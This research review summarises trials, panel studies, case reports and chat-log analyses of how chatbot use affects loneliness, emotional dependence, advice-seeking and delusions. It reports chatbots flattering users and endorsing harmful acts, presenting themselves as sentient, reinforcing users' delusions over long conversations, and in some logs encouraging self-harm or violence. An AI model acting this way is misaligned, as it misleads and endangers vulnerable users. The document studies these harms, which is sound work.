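Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked a random half of a large sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day, for 28 days, with any AI tool they liked. The other half carried on as usual, which provided the comparison that the OpenAI and MIT trial lacked. The people assigned to the conversations became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood, and ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the sample was 12,365 people and that participants rated the conversations as pleasant.

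This trial is the best evidence so far that personal conversations with AI can make people lonelier within a month, but the harm may be slight. In their analysis plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), the researchers expected to be able to detect an effect as small as 0.06 standard deviations, so a statistically significant result could still be small. They also relied on participants' own reports of how often they had these conversations, and never saw the content. People in the control group could keep using AI, so the trial compares more personal use with less.

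The result also leaves open whether the AI caused the harm. Someone who describes their worries every day may feel worse even if they only write them in a notebook. A smaller Canadian trial compared a chatbot with a journal. *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (University of British Columbia, 2026) reports that researchers randomly assigned 296 new students to text another student, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write one sentence in a journal every day for two weeks. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

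Comparing the two trials can't show when the harm begins. The Canadian trial found no harm after two weeks and the French trial found some after four, but the Canadian trial had only about 100 people in each group and could easily have missed a small effect that was already there. It also tested a different chatbot on a different population.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) also had a small sample. It assigned 183 people either to talk to a companion chatbot or to play word games for 21 days, and found no significant overall effect on social health or relationships. People who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported that it had affected their relationships more. But this perception was not randomly assigned, and people who especially wanted company were also more inclined to see the chatbot as humanlike, so their desire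 for company may explain the link.

### Trials that found a benefit

Other trials found that chatbots helped. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) reviews several, including experiments by De Freitas's own group in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a human stranger. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school magazine, describes one experiment in which people talked to a friendly chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week. They felt less lonely after the conversations, but the relief did not build from day to day.

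These findings and the French ones can both be true. De Freitas and his colleagues measured how lonely people felt around the time of a conversation, while Fréget and colleagues asked about their lives after a month. A person may feel better after every conversation and still see less of their friends by the end of the month. Kirk and colleagues found something similar with mood. It rose more after conversations with warm models, but this extra lift shrank over the weeks and never led to better health.

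De Freitas also cites a six-week study in which college students who used a wellness-oriented AI companion became less lonely, felt more connected to their university, and improved in well-being compared with students who did not have the app. The study ran longer than any of the trials that found harm, and it counts against the idea that enough weeks with a chatbot will harm anyone. The difference in results is most likely due to the product, since an app designed to support well-being may behave quite differently from a general chatbot or a romantic companion. The study is therefore not evidence that a model trained to please its users is safe.

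Results may also depend on who takes part. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness* covers a randomised trial with 120 severely lonely students, who benefited from using Replika, a companion app. Severely lonely people have fewer friendships for a chatbot to crowd out and more room to improve. They might also be at the greatest risk of dependence, which a drop in loneliness does not rule out.

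### Taking the chatbot away

A trial that introduces people to a chatbot takes time because exposure has to accumulate. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, avoided this delay by recruiting 625 Americans who already used ChatGPT and randomly assigning them to go without AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. A browser extension blocked more than thirty services and checked whether anyone had sent ChatGPT a message during the ban. About 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and they seldom discussed relationships with it.

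Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. People without AI also reported meeting more people in person and having more social support. Some said they had asked relatives or colleagues about things, such as recipes, that they would otherwise have asked a chatbot about. The researchers found no significant effect on mood or general well-being. If the result holds up, a chatbot can make people lonelier even when they don't treat it as a friend, because they no longer need to ask other people for help.

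The gap in socialising between the groups grew daily and was still growing when the trial ended, which suggests that the full effect of stopping takes longer than two weeks to appear. Stopping also reduced loneliness more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but the number of minutes people spent on it each day made no difference to the reduction.

That would fit a habit that slowly replaces contact with other people. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to open an account in 2023 or 2026, and early adopters may differ from later ones in their jobs, ages or friendships. They also excluded anyone who used ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day, so they could not see whether very light use is safer.

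Two weeks after the ban ended, the loneliness gap was still there, at 0.16 standard deviations. The two-week group now also felt more competent and more in control of their lives than the one-day group. Neither difference had been significant on the last day of the ban, so a study that ended then would have missed both. The participants may still have been using AI less. They said they were, but the logs some of them shared showed no clear difference between the groups.

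The follow-up had 442 respondents, so almost three in ten of the original participants were missing. By the end of the ban, 26% of the one-day group had dropped out, compared with only 14% of the two-week group, who stood to earn a bigger bonus. Zhao and colleagues reweighted the data to allow for this and got similar results for the end of the ban.

Everyone in the trial had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, which is a bigger worry for the study of dependence. People who feel unable to stop would probably have refused, so the trial may have left out the users who would find two weeks without a chatbot hardest. Participants also knew which group they were in, and people who expect a break from technology to help them may report that it did.

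A trial that removes AI also measures a different effect from one that introduces it. A person who stops using AI after two years might become less lonely because they rediscover old habits, even if starting to use it had never made them lonely. Removal trials can also only examine products that people already use. A two-week trial can show what years of using earlier versions of ChatGPT may have done, but it can't show what an unreleased version will do.

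### Panels of companion users

Longer studies have mostly been panels, which survey the same people repeatedly without assigning them to anything. Folk and Dunn followed people in four countries for 12 months. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, people who felt emotionally isolated later used chatbots more for company, and people who used them more for company felt more isolated four months later. Social connection, which is more stable, did not fall significantly with chatbot use.

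Because loneliness and chatbot use seem to increase each other, a single survey of lonely users would overstate how much chatbots contribute to loneliness. A panel study helps by showing which came first, but something else, such as a bereavement or a new job in another city, could still drive both. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness* reports that the researchers urged caution because their analyses were exploratory.

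Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. People who had used the chatbots more intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and later used them more for companionship and shared more personal information with them. Sustained use was associated with lower well-being, mainly because heavier users spent less time with other people in person.

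Chatbot use at the start was linked to well-being a year later only indirectly, through how much people were still using the chatbots at the second survey. The researchers asked about that use, time with other people and well-being in the same survey, so they can't tell which changed first. Someone who lost touch with friends between the surveys might have turned back to the chatbot as a result. Nearly two thirds of the original users did not answer the second survey, and they may include people who had been badly harmed or had lost interest.

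### How soon the effects appear

The table shows when researchers first looked for some of the main effects and what they found. The timing sets only an upper limit on latency.

| Effect | First measurement | Course over time |
|---|---|---|
| Relief from loneliness | Right after a 15-minute conversation | Recurs daily for a week without building up |
| Preference for AI as a confidant | Right after a five-minute conversation | Also shifts over 28 days if the conversations turn personal |
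| Seeing the chatbot as more of a friend | End of week one | Stable afterwards |
| Extra reliance after emotional conversations | End of week one, 7 points | 10 points by week four |
| Sadness when conversations end | End of week one | Rises mainly in week four, as the trial closes |
| More loneliness from daily personal conversations | Day 28 | Present at the first check |
| More emotional isolation after social use | Four months | Present at the first check |

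The earlier entries mostly concern how people feel about the chatbot, and the later ones concern harms to their lives. This could be because attachment forms within days but takes weeks to affect friendships. But researchers also tend to ask about the chatbot straight away and about loneliness only at the end, which would produce much the same order. Fréget and colleagues took no measurements between the first day and about the 28th, so the loneliness they found might have been detectable after ten days.

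The evidence on reliance is clearer because Kirk and colleagues measured it weekly. About 70% of the week-four gap in reliance between emotional and political conversations was already present after one week. A one-week trial before launch could have detected that gap, though it would have underestimated its size. Such a trial might have found little of the sadness at losing access, unless researchers also removed the chatbot at the end.

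None of the randomised trials described here kept people in their assigned groups for more than six weeks, and the longest controlled studies that Mitchell and colleagues list ran for twelve weeks. The panel studies cover about a year but can't separate the effects of a chatbot from the reasons people use it. So no experiment has shown whether attachment keeps growing after three months, levels off or fades as people lose interest, and a four-week trial is too short to show which happens.

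The trials also did not assign anyone to the hours of nightly use that families describe. They asked people, mostly students or members of the general population, to talk for a few minutes a day. Assigning much heavier use would be hard to justify ethically, and severe dependence is probably rare enough that a trial of a few hundred people might include nobody who develops it. It would be easier for Kirk and colleagues to contact their participants again. They already know who came to want the AI more while liking it less, and could ask whether those people still use a chatbot for company and whether they have tried to stop.

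## Effects of sycophantic advice, at once and over three weeks

A chatbot's warmth can vary independently of how much it agrees with its user. The trials of emotional dependence mostly varied warmth, topic or amount of use. Other researchers have varied agreement to see how it affects people who ask for advice and are told they are right. Most of these experiments stop after one conversation, but one team continued for three weeks.

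### How often models side with the user

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 3,027 requests for personal advice, 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements describing possibly harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. Another model labelled whether each reply explicitly endorsed the user's action. The score is the share of endorsements among replies that took a side.

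Cheng and colleagues report that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, which probably means 49 percentage points. On the advice questions, people endorsed 39% of the actions and the models' average rate was 48% higher. That would be about 87% if the difference is in percentage points, or 58% if it is relative. The paper's chart labels each model with its difference from the human rate, which supports the first reading. On the Reddit posts, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. Cheng and colleagues picked only posts that the community had condemned, so the human rate is zero and no relative difference can be calculated.

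The scores also leave out replies that took no side. A typical model gave an explicit verdict on only 885 of the advice questions and 1,432 of the harmful statements. The models endorsed 47% of the harmful acts they took a position on, or roughly a tenth of all the harmful statements. The neutral replies could still be harmful, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often read such replies as approval.

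Cheng and colleagues explained in a 2025 preprint that the human answers to the advice questions came from top-voted Reddit replies and professional columnists. These outsiders had no stake in the matter, whereas a friend might take the user's side more often. When a letter in Science questioned their methods, the researchers conceded in their response, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, that any single human baseline is imperfect. They had obtained similar results when they compared the models with paid online workers, but nobody knows how the models would compare with people's friends.

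### After one conversation

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dilemma taken from Reddit, and read a reply that either endorsed what they had done or agreed with the Reddit verdict. In the third, they discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot. The table gives the difference a sycophantic reply made, in points on a 7-point scale. "Repair" means apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour.

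| Set-up | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, reply in a warm or machine-like style | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dilemma, reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Live chat of eight rounds about a real quarrel | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest in the live chats, which are closest to ordinary use, but still large for a few minutes of conversation. Neither a warmer tone nor the belief that a human had written the reply significantly changed the effects. Participants who imagined a dilemma also wrote a message to the other person involved. About 75% apologised or admitted fault after a reply that disapproved of their conduct, compared with 50% after one that endorsed it.

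Cheng and colleagues compared sycophantic replies with replies that disapproved of the user, and had no neutral group. The gap they found could arise because flattery made people surer they were in the right, because criticism made them less sure, or both. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) used a neutral model for comparison. In one experiment with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation did not lead participants to blame the other person more or to consider that person's perspective less. This suggests that criticism accounts for some of the gap in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, though it is not a failed replication, because blaming someone else is not quite the same as feeling in the right.

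Participants also answered straight after the conversation. A person who was unwilling to apologise at that moment may have apologised the next morning, and the experiments can't show how often that happened.

### A contrary result on decisions

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) is the most serious challenge to the idea that sycophantic advice distorts judgement. In the study, about 1,500 Americans each made ten decisions, drawn from 30 tasks such as dividing money with a stranger, choosing investments or estimating a tax bill. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or talked to a chatbot for up to four minutes before deciding. If flattery pushes people further towards what they already favour, people with opposite leanings should end up further apart.

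Users' views ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together. The chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, but the other 38% and the facts it supplied apparently had more influence. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann asked to predict the result, 82% expected the chatbot to move people's views further apart.

In another condition, instructions to make the user feel confident raised the supporting share to 77%. Convergence fell to 0.03 standard deviations, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. The extra sycophancy therefore removed most of the advice's benefit, but it didn't leave people more extreme than those who had no advice.

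The result of a test therefore depends on the comparison. A developer may find clear damage when comparing a flattering update with the previous version, but none when comparing it with no chatbot. The decisions in this experiment, such as estimating a tax bill, also differ from quarrels because few people's self-respect depends on them and a chatbot can help by supplying a fact.

Repetition might even help. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than others, and Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users who expect flattery may learn to discount it. But the researchers did not randomly assign how often people used AI, and each participant made all ten decisions in about an hour.

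### Three weeks of advice

Ibrahim and colleagues ran the trial that bears most directly on repetition. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to four groups. Three groups talked to versions of GPT-4o:

- a sycophantic version that agreed with users and supported their reasoning
- a neutral version that offered several perspectives without taking sides
- a challenging version that questioned their views.

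The fourth group had no assigned AI and answered only the opening and closing surveys. Everyone else had 12 conversations over three weeks on personal topics chosen from a list of 16. Each conversation had at least seven exchanges.

Each week, the researchers asked participants how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their assigned AI and from close friends and family. Participants still favoured friends and family, but on a 7-point scale the gap was 0.37 points smaller in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group (standardised difference d = 0.19).

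Researchers calculate d by dividing the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation, which lets them compare results from different scales. Satisfaction with real-world social contact averaged 5.51 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group. Individual scores had a standard deviation of a little under one point, so the 0.19-point difference gives a d of 0.20. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than one from the sycophantic group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

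The sycophantic group spent just as much time with other people as the neutral group (d = −0.03) but enjoyed it slightly less. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute this to participants comparing the people in their lives with the AI. The neutral group felt 0.56 points better understood by those people than by the AI, while the difference was only 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. Statistically, this smaller gap accounted for about 41% of the effect on satisfaction. The explanation is plausible but not proven, because the researchers randomly assigned the chatbot and not the feeling of being understood.

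Social time did not change here, but both groups talked to a chatbot equally often, so comparing them could not show whether chatbot use in general takes time away from friends. The result is therefore compatible with Zhao and colleagues' finding that people who gave up AI for two weeks reported more social contact.

The trial's findings are tentative. Ibrahim and colleagues named four primary outcomes in advance, and the sycophantic and neutral groups differed on only one, the shift in advice-seeking. The sycophantic group felt no less understood by other people, showed no less intellectual humility and did not rate themselves more favourably against the average person. Satisfaction with social contact was an exploratory measure. The corrected p-values were 0.022 for satisfaction and 0.034 for advice-seeking, so another trial could fail to find either effect.

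The researchers also wrote the topics around questionable choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because agreement is most likely to cause harm in such cases. Someone who mostly asks a chatbot about recipes would presumably be affected less.

The lack of memory between chats, by contrast, probably made the trial understate the effects of sycophancy. The software erased the history after every conversation, whereas many products now store what users tell them. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) provides evidence that memory systems may make models more sycophantic. Dana Calacci of Pennsylvania State University, quoted in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, has found that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer a user interacts with a model. If so, a real product might be more sycophantic by the third week than the trial's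 sycophantic version, which was held at a constant strength.

Finally, the outcomes are participants' own reports, and what people say about advice can differ from what they do with it. Someone who says they would take a problem to a chatbot may still ring their sister. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, a 2026 experiment, found that participants preferred AI advice, but that neither AI nor human advice changed how much of a possible £97 prize they gave to charity.

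### What a shorter trial would have found

If a sycophantic model changes people's answers by the same amount in the first week and the third, the effect has lasted but not grown. It has grown only if the gap between that model's users and the comparison group widens.

By that standard, the shift in advice-seeking was mostly immediate. Ibrahim and colleagues report that it emerged early and persisted through all three weeks. The first weekly survey came after about four conversations, so a one-week trial with the same question, the same neutral comparison and enough people could probably have detected it. For this effect, it is wrong to claim that no early measure can replace weeks of observation.

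Some related changes appear after a single sycophantic conversation, so a developer could test for them in an afternoon. In a separate experiment with 592 people, Ibrahim and colleagues asked participants to discuss a personal situation with an AI and then imagine discussing it with someone close to them. After a sycophantic conversation, people expected to need more effort to make that person understand (d = 0.18). They were also more likely to feel that they had already talked the matter through enough (d = 0.26).

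The sycophantic group reported feeling more understood by the AI than the neutral group from the start, and this feeling also grew faster over the sessions. The model had no memory of earlier chats, so the change must have been in the participants. Perhaps they learned to explain themselves or grew used to confiding in a machine. The other session ratings, such as mood and certainty, stayed flat or fell slightly.

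The growth was small and is a little less certain than it looks. Ibrahim and colleagues had planned a statistical model that let each person's trend differ, but they used a simpler one that let only people's starting levels differ. The simpler model can understate the uncertainty about change over time.

A short test would therefore have caught the shift in advice-seeking and the higher starting level of feeling understood, but missed how much that feeling later grew. It is unclear whether it would have caught the drop in satisfaction with other people, because the published comparison covers the three weeks as a whole and doesn't show when the drop began. No one knows whether people who are slightly less satisfied with their friends after three weeks see less of them after a year.

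### Why user preference is a poor test

Developers already collect a quick measure of whether people like a model. Ibrahim and colleagues gave 500 people short conversations with the sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions, without labels, and asked which they would most want to continue with. Participants chose the sycophantic version 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance, so a developer who relied on this preference would release that version.

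People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. In the three-week trial, feeling understood by the AI was the strongest statistical explanation for the shift towards AI advice, accounting for 59% of it. Feeling understood may therefore both lead people to prefer a model and draw them away from their friends, so a better rating could accompany a worse outcome. But developers can't treat popularity alone as a warning sign, because people also like models that help them.

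Other experiments suggest that users don't always want more flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), moderate validation earned more trust than excessive validation, which made the AI seem biased and too eager to please. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that, in ratings collected for training, the replies people preferred were only somewhat more validating on average, and the largest differences often came where agreement was appropriate.

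Conlon and Schwardmann tested 102 other models and found that all favoured the user's leaning, but with no upward trend since 2024. This is mildly reassuring about where the market is heading. User preference is still a poor test for harm, though, because users may be content with a level of sycophancy that already affects them.

Users can also give similar ratings to models that behave very differently. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model different instructions and measured how often it was accurate after a user repeatedly pushed a wrong answer. Accuracy was 82% for a version told to put accuracy first, 60% with no special instructions and 9% for the most sycophantic version. When people discussed policy questions or their own writing with these versions, they rated the most accurate one as the least respectful and least satisfying. They rated the other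 two about the same, although their accuracy differed by about 50 points. Each study had only around 50 people per version, so a modest difference in ratings could have gone undetected.

Sycophancy is hard for users to recognise during a conversation. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated the sycophantic and non-sycophantic models as equally objective (Stanford University, 2026). This may be because the models rarely told users outright that they were right and expressed agreement in neutral, academic language.

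Recognising sycophancy may not be enough to protect people from it either. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a sycophantic chatbot about a real conflict. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong. The warning lowered their trust in the chatbot and their wish to use it again. It did not reliably make them feel less in the right or more willing to repair the relationship, though the results don't rule out a small benefit. A developer who saw trust fall after adding such a label would still have to ask people about their conflicts to find out whether it had reduced the chatbot's influence.

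## Delusions reinforced in long conversations

A sycophantic chatbot can reinforce a user's delusions, sometimes over thousands of messages. This is rarer than leaving someone too sure of their side in a quarrel with a friend, but it does more damage. Researchers can't ethically run a randomised trial in which some people get a chatbot that feeds their delusions, so they rely on case reports, donated chat logs and hospital records. All of these start with people who are already ill, which makes it hard to work out what the chatbot contributed.

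### What clinicians mean by a delusion

The DSM-5, the main American diagnostic manual, defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence", and the review *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* uses the same definition. Someone who thinks they have disproved relativity is mistaken if they give up the idea when a physicist points out the error, but may have a delusion if they decide that the physicist is part of a cover-up. Grandiose delusions concern special powers or a mission, persecutory delusions concern enemies, and delusions of reference involve finding messages to oneself in ordinary events such as the news.

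Psychosis is a broader term for losing touch with reality, and can include delusions, hallucinations and disorganised speech. Delusions can also occur in mania, a state of abnormally high mood and energy in which people often sleep very little.

Mildly delusional ideas are fairly common in the general population. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Dynamics of Delusion* that clinically serious ones differ in how much they preoccupy and distress a person and how firmly the person holds them. A chatbot could therefore do harm by keeping someone absorbed in a delusional idea they already had, even if it introduced no new ones.

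"AI psychosis" is a press term, not a diagnosis. Hudon and Stip (2025) use it strictly as a descriptive label in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”*. Joseph Pierre, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, prefers "AI-associated psychosis", according to López González in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. A diagnosis should help a doctor predict an illness's likely course and choose a treatment, but the press term covers people with quite different illnesses. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) identified 28 patients whose psychosis had apparently worsened with chatbot use. The patients had seven different primary diagnoses between them, including schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and substance-induced psychosis.

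### Cause, worsening or symptom

Karthik Sarma, a colleague of Pierre's, told López González that heavy chatbot use could relate to psychosis in three ways. It could be a symptom, like the many showers one of Sarma's patients takes when becoming manic, which don't cause the mania. Chatbot use could also trigger psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, as some drugs can. Or it could make an illness that was coming anyway start sooner or become more severe.

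In published cases, it is often hard to tell how much the chatbot contributed to the delusion. Pierre and Sarma's team treated a woman with no history of psychosis who became convinced, after several sleepless days of heavy chatbot use, that her dead brother had left behind a digital version of himself. The chatbot told her she wasn't crazy. But she was taking prescribed stimulants and had a tendency to magical thinking, and the lost sleep alone could have put her at risk.

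Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents took her to an emergency department with delusions and a week of total insomnia. They had found a log of thousands of chatbot messages going back three months, in which the chatbot suggested she had supernatural powers. Doctors later diagnosed bipolar disorder, so she might have become ill without the chatbot, and the messaging could have been an early sign of the disorder.

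The order of events is clearer in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026). A 19-year-old man believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission, and doctors had diagnosed psychosis and started treatment before he began spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. The chatbot can't have caused his illness, though it may be one reason he responded poorly to medication. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, Shah and Morrin (2026) also did not consider the chatbot the primary cause, even though it had supported their patient's delusions and contradicted medical advice.

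A transcript in which a chatbot agrees with a delusion is compatible with all three of Sarma's possibilities. To tell them apart, a researcher needs to know what the person was like before the heavy use began and estimate how the illness would have progressed without that use.

### A man who became manic over eight weeks

*First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Munkholm and Østergaard, 2026) reports a case with fewer obvious complications. The patient was a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. He began using ChatGPT intensely for his master's thesis, then gradually moved on to deeply personal matters, at first for advice on self-development.

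Over eight weeks of intense use, he developed severe mania with delusions of grandeur and reference. He believed he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market, which would protect Europe from the tariffs the United States imposed in April 2025. ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs, and he contacted several politicians about them.

As his behaviour grew more erratic, he voluntarily entered a psychiatric ward. Doctors found no physical illness or drug use that could explain his condition. They gave him benzodiazepines, a type of sedative, against his will. His mania and delusions gradually faded after he left. Seven months after discharge, he had no psychiatric symptoms and was working full-time.

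The man had an ordinary reason to use ChatGPT heavily and was apparently well when he started, so his case is a counterexample to the idea that only people with a known psychiatric history develop such delusions. He went from thesis work to a severe delusion within two months, a period longer than any outside testing that developers have reported.

The case can't show that he would have stayed well without ChatGPT. Mania often first appears in early adulthood, and a student finishing a thesis may be short of sleep, which can help trigger mania. His turn to long personal conversations could itself have been an early symptom. Munkholm and Østergaard conclude that the case supports the idea that chatbots can lead to severe delusions, but it would also fit a first manic episode that happened to begin in a heavy user. One patient also can't show how common such episodes are.

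In *Chatbots and delusions*, Østergaard argues that confirming false beliefs is probably not the main way that a chatbot would induce mania. He suspects that it might instead lift the user's mood and self-esteem, match the pace of racing thoughts, fuel hypersexuality or reduce the user's sleep. If lost sleep caused most of the harm in this man's case, a chatbot that disagreed with him but kept him up until four in the morning might have been nearly as dangerous, and a test that scored only agreement would miss that risk.

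### Chat logs from 19 users

Chat logs record what a chatbot wrote, which patients and relatives may misremember. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed logs from 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. Some of them answered a survey, and others came through journalists or the Human Line Project, a support group for victims. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The median conversation had 14 messages but the average had 82, so a few very long conversations must account for much of the total. About 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o.

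The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for things a user or chatbot might do in a message. They gave an AI model each message along with the three before it, and the model scored how well each code fit the message, from 0 to 10. For most codes, the researchers counted a score of seven or more as a match. They also coded 560 messages by hand, and the AI's labels matched the majority human judgment 78% of the time. This gave a kappa of 0.57, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement among the human raters was 0.61 on a similar measure, so people also found these messages hard to classify.

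| Behaviour | How often |
|---|---|
| User shows delusional thinking | 15.5% of user messages |
| Chatbot presents itself as sentient | 21.2% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot restates the user's words to show understanding | 36.3% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot tells the user that others admire them | 3.6% of chatbot messages |

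Six of the codes count as sycophancy, including the last three in the table. Moore and colleagues' chart shows sycophancy in more than 70% of chatbot messages, while their introduction gives a figure of more than 80%. The chart averages individual participants' rates, which may explain the difference.

Neither figure has a comparison group, because nobody coded ordinary logs in the same way. Chatbots restate people's words in harmless conversations too. The researchers also excluded logs without signs of delusion, so the logs can't show how often heavy use leads to delusions.

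When users were in danger, the chatbots responded inconsistently. Two researchers checked by hand every message that the AI had labelled as suicidal or violent, and confirmed 69 suicidal and 82 violent messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm after 56% of the suicidal messages and encouraged or enabled it after about 10%. They discouraged violence after only 17% of the violent messages and encouraged it after a third.

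After a message expressing romantic interest, the rest of the conversation tended to last more than twice as long. Affection may keep people talking, or people who already plan to talk for a long time may be more likely to become affectionate.

Users can also carry a delusion from one conversation to the next. One participant had the chatbot write a message that would preserve its personality, then pasted it into multiple new conversations. A user who does this can bring the chatbot back to the same delusion within minutes of starting a new chat, so the length of a single conversation may be a poor measure of exposure.

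### Mutual belief amplification

Mehta and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Moore's, used what appear to be nearly the same logs to study who was influencing whom. They labelled each message by whether it endorsed a delusion, and found that 28.6% of chatbot messages and 15.3% of user messages did, though longer chatbot messages could explain the difference.

In their statistical model, each delusional message makes later ones more likely, and the effect fades with every turn. The model has four pathways, because users and chatbots can each influence both themselves and each other. For a chatbot's reply, it takes this form:

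log-odds of endorsing a delusion = baseline + 5.68 × U + 1.25 × C

U is the sum of the user's earlier delusional messages and C is the sum of the chatbot's, with older messages counting for less. An increase of 1 in the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The equation for a user's message has the same form with different numbers. The half-life in the table is the number of turns a message takes to lose half its influence.

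| Pathway | Strength | Half-life in turns | Average influence in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot ("mirroring") | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user ("reinforcement") | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User to self ("entrenchment") | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to self ("self-consistency") | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A user's delusional message strongly influences the chatbot, but that influence falls by 78% with each turn. The chatbot's own delusional replies have a weaker effect on its later replies, but this effect falls by only 24% per turn, so it accumulates. If the chatbot endorsed the delusion in every reply, the accumulated influence on its next reply would level off at about 4.2 times that of a single reply. For a user's delusional messages, the figure is only 1.3.

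This is why, in the logs, the chatbot's earlier replies have the largest average influence on its later ones. An influence of that size would raise a 5% chance of a delusional message to about 14%, compared with about 7% for the chatbot's average influence on the user.

A language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. Suppose a user asks whether a pattern in some equations means anything, and the chatbot calls it a breakthrough. The user may then ask only for help drawing a diagram, but the word "breakthrough" is still in the conversation, and the chatbot's next reply is likely to be consistent with it. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel, which keeps turning after the push ends.

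A longer conversation gives the chatbot more chances to endorse a delusion for the first time, and each endorsement makes further ones more likely. A test that sends one message in a new conversation cannot detect this. Mehta and colleagues recommend also testing whether a chatbot can recover after a bad reply.

However, the model measures time in turns. In it, the chatbot's influence on itself reaches more than 90% of its maximum after about ten delusional replies in a row, which a heavy user could get through in an hour. This part of the harm may therefore be quick to reproduce before launch. *DelusionEval* (2026) reproduced it with conversation histories from 18 users and found that current chatbots still show these behaviours. The model does not cover effects on a user's sleep or friendships over the following weeks.

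To test whether chatbots influence users, Mehta and colleagues fitted a second version of their model in which the chatbot could echo the user but not influence them. This version fitted the messages significantly worse. A chatbot's delusional messages therefore help to predict what the user will write next, even after allowing for what the user has already written. Statisticians call this Granger causality, which does not prove that the chatbot's messages cause the user's.

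A shared topic could produce a similar pattern. If a user and a chatbot spend an hour on a delusional theory, both will write a run of delusional messages, and the model's estimate of influence may reflect the topic instead. The labelling could add to the problem, because the AI read the three preceding messages as context and may have labelled a message delusional only because those messages were.

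Researchers could check the self-consistency result without putting anyone at risk. They could take a stored conversation, replace the chatbot's earlier endorsements with neutral replies and see whether its next answer changes.

### Hospital records and their denominators

Bergson and colleagues searched for AI-related words in the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They kept only patients with a psychotic disorder and read the notes, which left 73 people. In 28 of them, chatbot use had apparently worsened the psychosis, and 61% of these were patients having their first episode of psychosis. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use, and 17 had used AI harmlessly, for example to find recipes.

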